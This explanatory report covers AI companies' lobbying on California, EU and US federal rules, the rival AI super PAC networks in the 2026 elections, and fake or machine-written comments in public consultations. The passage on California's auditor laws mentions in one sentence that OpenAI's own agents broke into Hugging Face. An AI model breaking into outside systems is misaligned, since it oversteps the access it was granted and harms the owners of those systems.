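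Each company also has a reason to leave lobbying to others. If Meta defeats a rule that would have applied to everyone, OpenAI benefits without paying. Trade associations partly solve this problem by sharing the cost, and their position can look like the consensus of the whole industry. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues called them by far the biggest channel of influence. AI executives also get some access for free, because politicians want to meet them.

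The size of a company's lobbying budget doesn't reliably show how much influence it has. The outcomes of particular laws are better evidence.

### California's two safety bills

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them.

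OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred, and the legislature made versions of both changes. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

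Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. Wei and colleagues found companies promoting a similar position, that governments should regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. But some academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, so we can't tell how much the companies' lobbying contributed to the veto.

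A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Its main duties, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, require certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments, and several trade groups opposed the bill.

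| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The safety law California eventually passed dropped the SB 1047 requirements that would have cost companies most. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The companies that fought SB 1047 therefore benefited from its defeat, although California still gained its first safety law.

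One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that compliance costs them little and rivals have to match them. SB 53 fits, because the leading developers had already published safety frameworks. The law turns this voluntary practice into a duty with penalties. But a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so in February 2026 the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

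### The EU AI Act and its delay

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The arrival of ChatGPT raised the question of whether the Act should also regulate the general-purpose models behind such products. OpenAI had already told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, according to documents that Time published in 2023. The final Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

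Late in 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose AI models to codes of conduct written by the industry. Two of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. The EU's AI Act still puts binding duties on developers of these models, with extra ones for the most powerful. But it exempts open-source models from some of the duties, and one interviewee said that companies had tried to widen that exemption and to raise the computing threshold that defines the most powerful models.

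Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, collected 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations on the Act. They found 249 cases that fitted their list of 27 patterns of capture. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The counts measure how often such conduct appears in coverage of the events, not whether it changed the Act. They also include companies' sincere arguments that a rule would harm innovation.

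Companies got more of what they wanted after the Act passed. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone important parts of it for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It delayed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

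The companies had asked for a 24-month delay and received 16 months for some rules and 12 for others. But even a regulator that ignored lobbyists might have postponed the deadline, because the technical standards were late and companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. The Omnibus also banned AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. Many of the companies that asked for the delay were businesses that use AI, not developers of powerful models, and the Omnibus mostly postponed duties on particular uses of AI.

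### The fight over state laws in America

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most American rules on AI come from the states. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA. The industry has mainly asked for preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. To show why, Schruers fairly points out that some state laws make websites verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so.

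CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. A legislator who doubted the number would need an economist with time to redo the calculation, and few advocacy groups could provide one.

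In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Large technology companies strongly supported the ban. Amelia Minkin of Issue One found that eight of them spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, though not all of it on this issue. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, played a key role in defeating the ban even though President Trump supported it.

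The Trump administration then tried to achieve much of the same by other means.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling against a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asked Congress to stop states regulating AI development | Congress had not enacted it |
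| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | Two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas | Being rewritten to let stronger state laws stand |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and the objection from EPIC, a privacy group, that only Congress can override state laws. The White House framework would let states keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws but bar them from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

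The administration might have done all this even if no company had asked, because it regards AI as a race with China and dislikes regulation in general. But the companies had pushed in this direction too. In March 2025, according to Exame, OpenAI proposed that the government give AI companies regulatory relief in return for their cooperation.

Colorado may be the best example of a state weakening a law under pressure. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably weren't the only cause, since Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original and Colorado had already delayed it once. Pressure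 failed in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law after CCIA, a tech industry group, asked him to veto it.

Preemption can also come with strict rules. A draft by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, published in June, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have faced licensed auditors every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For those developers, this would have been much stricter than SB 53, but the audits would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

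The industry's prospects worsened in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, then published an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which they have spent two years trying to end.

### When companies support the rules

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for officially recognised independent auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register that anyone auditing compliance with California's AI laws must join by 2029. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that the state would end up with its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing.

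Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, and a company that chooses an audit may reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory, so it may simply prefer rules that cost it little. But it may also have changed its mind. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and on the day Newsom signed the laws, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. We would learn more from its response to a bill like the June draft, particularly if the bill let stricter state laws stand.

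The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four commitments:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and stops them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
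4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The one-page accord creates no legal duties, names no common auditor and sets no common testing method. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". The June draft would have required auditors to be licensed and given them full access to a company's records, staff and systems. The accord lets a company choose its auditor, decide what the auditor sees and stop complying without paying a fine.

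Interviewees told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that voluntary commitments can set the agenda for later laws by persuading officials that companies are already being careful. The accord could have this effect, and it suited a president who had promised not to hold the industry back. It could also help those who want a law, because its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and legislators can now point out that six companies have called these controls critical to safety.

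Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence of either capture or agreement. A company that agrees with a rule should be willing to accept penalties for breaking it and say the same in private meetings as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve a company's interests. The traditional theory is that big companies ask for strict rules because small rivals can't afford to comply. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how companies can defeat a rule they dislike by calling it capture.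 Anthropic has faced accusations of capture for supporting safety laws. Such laws might hurt its competitors, but that doesn't show whether they would benefit the public.

### Companies against each other

AI companies often want different laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while trade groups representing other technology companies fought it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year ban on state laws.

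Anthropic and Nvidia disagree most sharply about chips. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied in 2025 on the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Anthropic supported the bill, and Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling abroad, opposed it. Both said their position was good for the country. The bill would also have helped Anthropic's business, because the company buys enormous amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill.

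Disputes like this help legislators, because each company has a reason to point out the weaknesses in the other's case. Legislators lose that help when the companies' interests coincide. For example, OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous models, but it could also help them coordinate in ways that hurt customers. Every large developer might benefit from it, so legislators would probably have to hear the case against it from someone else.

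## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

Besides lobbying legislators, a company can spend money to influence who gets elected. In the US it usually does this through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. For example, it can run advertisements praising a candidate, but it can't ask the candidate's campaign what to say in them. Super PACs have to name their donors, but non-profit groups that campaign on issues usually don't, so a donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to a non-profit that passes the money on to a super PAC.

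### A plan borrowed from crypto

The AI industry copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. The method, as Sledge (2026) describes it in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, is to build a huge fund, punish candidates who support regulations the industry dislikes, and give money to allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake bought $12 million of advertisements for the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to Sludge (2025), and Brown lost.

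An expensive campaign to defeat one legislator also warns the others. If they conclude that they could lose their seats for regulating the industry, the defeat can change their behaviour even if the super PAC never spends money on their races. Backing likely winners in both parties is a way to gain access, because some members of whichever party controls Congress will remember who helped them.

Two rival AI networks used versions of this plan in 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a spending-tracker page, describes the structure and donors of the first. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes the second.

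| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards and more power for the states |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, on condition that it isn't used in elections |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
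| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Arm that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI. The Brockmans gave as individuals, although Axios credited OpenAI itself with the network's early wins in the headline of *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state AI laws, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

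### Where the money came from and where it went

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts are for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Many people had assumed the first gift would pay for election advertising, until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had ruled this out.

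The sums are consistent with that. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of it came from Anthropic. Other donors had so far given at least $60 million, close to the $63 million that Public First says it spent on the midterms. But the condition separates the money less than it appears to, because a group that already has $40 million for education can put more of its other donations into elections.

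People at Anthropic also gave money without that restriction. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and some of the company's researchers donated directly to Public First's super PACs. Anthropic has a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which can give employees' voluntary donations to candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

Public First lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet Transformer calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. At the time, no other AI group that doesn't disclose its donors was passing money to super PACs this way.

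The complaint about Leading the Future concerns who received the money. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes the watchdog's complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. The watchdog says Think Big paid 96.8% of its spending to one newly formed company and American Mission paid 94.4% to another. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Together they had received $38.7 million by late October, based on figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

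Campaign Legal Center argues that these companies must be passing the work to established firms, which the super PACs are legally required to name. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The commission had too few members to act on the complaint, so nobody has ruled on it.

The firms may have been hidden because political consultants normally work for one party. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. The network told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas it promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

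### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for AI developers. When he ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. He was then far behind the leading Democratic candidates, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped him by making him the industry's first enemy.

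By the primary in June 2026, Think Big had spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. He came second with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

We can't tell whether the $8 million decided the race. The advertisements may have lost Bores those four points, but without them he might not have attracted the attention or the $15 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but he also told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

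Leading the Future's $8 million campaign in the Bores race gained it little on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million after heavy pressure from OpenAI's employees, according to a syndicated report on NDTV Profit. If the race caused both the donations and Brockman's decision, it shifted the balance of money by $45 million towards Leading the Future's opponents.

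The investor Ron Conway also said in October 2026 that he would not give to Leading the Future again. He had helped to fund it after breaking with Fairshake over its attack on Sherrod Brown.

### The November results

After the 3 November election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. One was the Mississippi Senate race, where it had backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) reported days later that she had lost to Colom. A win in the other race, which NDTV Profit did not name, would bring Leading the Future's total to 42.

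Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future's most expensive defeat of the general election was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The most recent estimate of the network's spending on her is $5.2 million, and earlier estimates go as low as $4.1 million.

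Totals for the two sides differ much more:

| Source | What it counts | Leading the Future | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, in UA.News | Reported spending on federal candidates, to 20 October | about $34 million | $39 million |
| Citation Needed | The same, in late November | $37.3 million | – |
| NDTV Profit | Midterm spending, reported after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million (Public First only) |

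The larger figures probably include spending that the smaller ones leave out, such as staff, general advertising about AI and state elections. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which isn't a federal office. The $63 million figure is Public First's own. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million counts money that AI donors gave to a wider set of groups, whether or not the groups spent it. Leading the Future alone still had about $20 million after the election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

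### Why winning 41 races proves little

A super PAC can win nearly every race by backing people who were going to win anyway. Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had a 30% chance. The expected number of winners would be

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 = 41.2.

With these invented odds, a network that changed no results would still back about 41 winners. To measure its influence on elections, we would need to know how much the money raised each candidate's chances, and nobody can observe the same race without the money.

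Much of the money went to safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future lost several of the closer races it entered, including House races in Montana and North Carolina where it spent over $500,000 on each candidate.

However, spending on a safe seat can still be useful. In a district that always elects a Republican, the Republican primary decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it, so advertising may have more effect. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won three such primaries on one night in March. An article on Rep. Lieu's office website later reported that 25 of the network's 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races by then. These results could mean that both networks spent their money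 very effectively, or that both were good at picking candidates who were already likely to win.

Spending by one network can also hide the effect of the other's. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that in a March primary in the state, Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. and Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million attacking him. Jackson lost, but both sums may have affected the vote and cancelled each other out.

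Win rates also don't measure deterrence, which was the point of punishing Bores. If a legislator drops an AI bill after watching him lose, that doesn't appear in any election result. Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after the network began its attacks, and checking whether those facing difficult primaries reduced their sponsorship most.

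So far there are mostly opinions, from people with a stake in the answer. Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, told Scripps News before the election that the spending was "absolutely working". Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" going into the Bores race but no longer scared politicians much afterward. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who objected to freezing state laws, was not deterred from attacking AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate, and he won in June, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports.

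The network may also have bought access for later use. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that a few allies in Congress can be enough to stop regulation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can block one, as Leading the Future's spokesman emphasized after the election. But blocking bills would achieve only half of what the network wants, because overriding the state laws would take a new act of Congress.

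### Voters who dislike AI

Leading the Future was also defending an unpopular cause. Gold reports a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a later CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% said development should continue. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

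Crypto was different because few Americans own it, so most voters had no strong opinion for Fairshake's money to overcome. The effect of Fairshake's attacks was also less lasting than it looked in 2024, since Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio in 2026, partly by campaigning on unease about data centres.

AI money may have become a liability. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher rules, commissioned the poll, and people don't always vote as they tell pollsters they will. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

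Still, Graham's defeat is poor evidence that voters were punishing the AI industry. Democrats took eight Senate seats from Republicans, and CBS News says an unpopular war in Iran and the cost of living shaped the election. Republicans without AI money also lost, as did several Republicans whom Public First had backed.

The winners the network backed didn't always do what it wanted. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed, even though the group had spent $2 million on his race. McAdams, who received about $1.1 million in support, called for "federal guardrails" after winning in Utah. His position conflicts less with the network's aims, because the network also wants a federal law, provided it is light.

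### Elon Musk's larger sums

Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit. That is nearly four times the two AI networks' combined $117 million and more than twice the $166 million that Fairshake spent.

Musk owns an AI company, but we can't treat all of his spending as an attempt to influence AI policy, because he has many other businesses and political aims and spent mainly to help Republicans. His spending does show that one owner can outspend an industry campaign. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it went to Texas, where Democrats then won nearly every statewide race. Very large sums didn't reliably win elections in 2026, though Musk's spending might have saved some Republicans from losing.

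### Whom the two networks represent

Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors' spending drowns out the views of ordinary Americans. Public First complicates this argument, because the stronger safeguards it calls for are closer to what most people tell pollsters they want. The group can also protect legislators who might otherwise be afraid to regulate AI. Without the group, Bores would have had far less help against an $8 million attack.

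But Public First's donors chose its priorities and candidates, not public opinion, and some of those donors work for Anthropic, which would be subject to the resulting laws. In a statement about its gift, Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, including its own, which could cost it a great deal. It also asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would help its business. These may be good policies, but a company with a different business might have paid to promote different ones.

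In the Illinois primaries, both networks also opposed some of the same candidates, progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology and higher taxes on the rich, according to AP. Voters would have had trouble working this out from the advertising, which seldom mentioned AI and focused mostly on resisting Trump. Advertisements must name their sponsor, but a name like Think Big or Jobs and Democracy doesn't tell viewers what the sponsor wants from Congress.

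In the primaries for Florida's 25th district, Think Big spent $310,000 supporting the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and Defending Our Values spent about $1.6 million to help the Republican Scott Singer win. Both main candidates in November had therefore received help from an AI-funded network, so voters who trusted neither network had to choose between the candidates on other grounds.

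## Can machine-written messages drown out citizens in public consultations?

Public consultations let people tell officials what they think of a proposed rule between elections, without hiring a lobbyist. An authority publishes its proposal and invites anyone to comment before it decides. US agencies call this notice and comment. According to the 2023 passage, companies could drown out the voices of citizens. In a consultation, this could happen through the volume of comments, because one operator with the right software can send more than all the people who write their own.

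### What officials do with the comments

A US federal agency reads the comments, decides whether to change its proposal, and publishes the final rule with answers to the significant objections. If it ignores one of these objections, a court can strike the rule down. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments for the federal government, point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. One letter from a chemist who shows that the agency misread a toxicity study should matter more than 10,000 copies of "I oppose this rule".

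*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that fake comments do limited damage. It calls the reaction to them "over-wrought" and blames a misunderstanding of what notice and comment is for. On this view, agencies don't count comments as votes, so fake ones can't decide the outcome by sheer number.

In practice the numbers still matter. Agency heads and board members are often politicians or answer to them, and a lopsided total gives them a reason, or an excuse, to side with the apparent majority. Journalists also report the totals, and in 2026 they cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the real number was about 165,000. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains how such totals could be inflated. The form on the government's main comment site let senders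 state how many people a submission represented, and the site added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, to the public count. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a land-management proposal, its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The method required no AI, and it worked until the government removed the question in September 2026.

Large numbers of comments also take up staff time. Marcum and Paine found an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on federal rules from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, though the early records are patchy. The totals depend largely on a small number of proposals that attract organised campaigns. Agencies can cope by treating identical letters as one. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, posts one representative copy in place of thousands.

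Language models threaten that shortcut because they can rewrite a letter 10,000 times so that no two copies match. An official then has to check whether any of them contains a new argument that the agency must answer. An agency that judges comments only by their substance, not their volume, is well protected against a crude flood of comments but less so against a sophisticated one.

### Three ways to fake a crowd

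News reports tend to describe all of this as AI flooding the system, but it involves three different practices:

| Practice | What is false | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Forging identities | The named person never sent the comment | Contacting some of the people named |
| Automating submissions | One operator poses as many people | Many submissions from a few computers, or at an unnatural pace |
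| Writing letters for real people to send | Sometimes nothing, sometimes the story or even the opinion | Asking senders whether the letter expresses their view |

A campaign can combine these tactics, and none of them requires AI. When Australia consulted on vaping rules, more than a quarter of the submissions from individual vape users contained text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry, according to SEATCA's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*.

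### Forged names

The largest documented case happened before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021).

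Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is nearly half of all the fake comments, at about 49 cents each. Fake comments also opposed repealing the net neutrality rules. A college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping them, The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports.

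The industry's campaign hired marketing firms, known as lead generators, to sign up supporters, but the firms invented supporters instead. James found no evidence that the internet providers took part in the fraud or directly knew of it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). She also did not find that they had broken New York law, though her report said their conduct "raises serious concerns", as Law&Crime noted. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in total, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The companies behind the campaign were not penalized. A sponsor can truthfully deny knowing about such fraud if it never asks how its contractor found so many supporters.

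The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal. They were meant to give him "volume and intellectual cover", a phrase quoted by the political news site The Contrarian.

Much the same seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, when the US Labor Department took comments on a plan to open Americans' retirement accounts to more private equity and cryptocurrency. The Daily Beast reports that Bloomberg examined some 12,000 comments in favour and found that they all followed one of five templates, arrived in nearly identical numbers each day for a week, and then stopped. At least two of the supposed authors were dead, and a retired professor said that the comment under his name did not reflect his views at all.

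Private equity firms wanted the change, which gives them a motive, but The Daily Beast's account doesn't identify a sponsor. It doesn't show that AI was used either, since a mail merge can put 12,000 names on five letters. About 30,000 comments opposed the plan, so if the suspicious ones are all fake, they made a one-sided response look contested.

Both campaigns were crude enough for investigators to spot. Schneier (2021), a security expert, made this point about the fake net neutrality comments and warned that AI could write large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

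There was already some evidence that he was right. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a field experiment on about 7,000 American state legislators. They sent more than 30,000 emails on six political issues, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Legislators answered the students' emails more often, but by less than two percentage points. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the email or gave it weight, since an office may send a standard answer to everything. But the legislators seldom treated GPT-3's emails as junk, and GPT-3 wrote much worse than today's models.

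### Automated answers

In October 2023 the UK government consulted the public on restricting tobacco and vapes. The health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, according to a paper in the journal Tobacco Control summarised in Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). All but two of the fraudulent responses chose the option opposing restrictions on disposable vapes.

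Among the 27,921 valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions, or about 22,200 people if everyone answered that question. Had officials counted the bots, support would have appeared to be

22,200 ÷ 118,756 ≈ 19%.

A four-to-one majority in favour would have looked like a four-to-one majority against.

Officials caught the bots before analysing the results. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, the entries arrived in quick succession from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* reported nearly 28,000 responses, which matches the number left after the bots were removed. The ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025.

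The researchers, from the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, compared the operation with tobacco companies' earlier attempts to influence consultations, but could not establish who had organised it, and nobody knows who paid for it. The term "AI bots" may also overstate the technology involved. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* reports that all the bots' responses were multiple-choice answers, which a short script can submit without a language model. The case is good evidence that someone automated a flood of responses, but we can learn little from it about what AI can add.

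### Letters that software writes for real people

An investigation by the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer found that the tobacco company Philip Morris had used AI to generate hundreds of fake "citizen" responses to a later European consultation, opposing tougher EU rules on vapes (DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*). The company had put up posters with QR codes in tobacco shops. A large majority of the Dutch parliament condemned the campaign, according to the anti-tobacco group Generation Without Tobacco (*Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*). Philip Morris denies rigging the consultation (Eunews' *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (2026)).

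The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as fake. If a smoker scans a code in a shop, reads a text drafted by the company's software and sends it because he agrees, a real citizen has expressed his own opinion. But the Commission would still be misled if it mistook hundreds of such texts for independently written letters.

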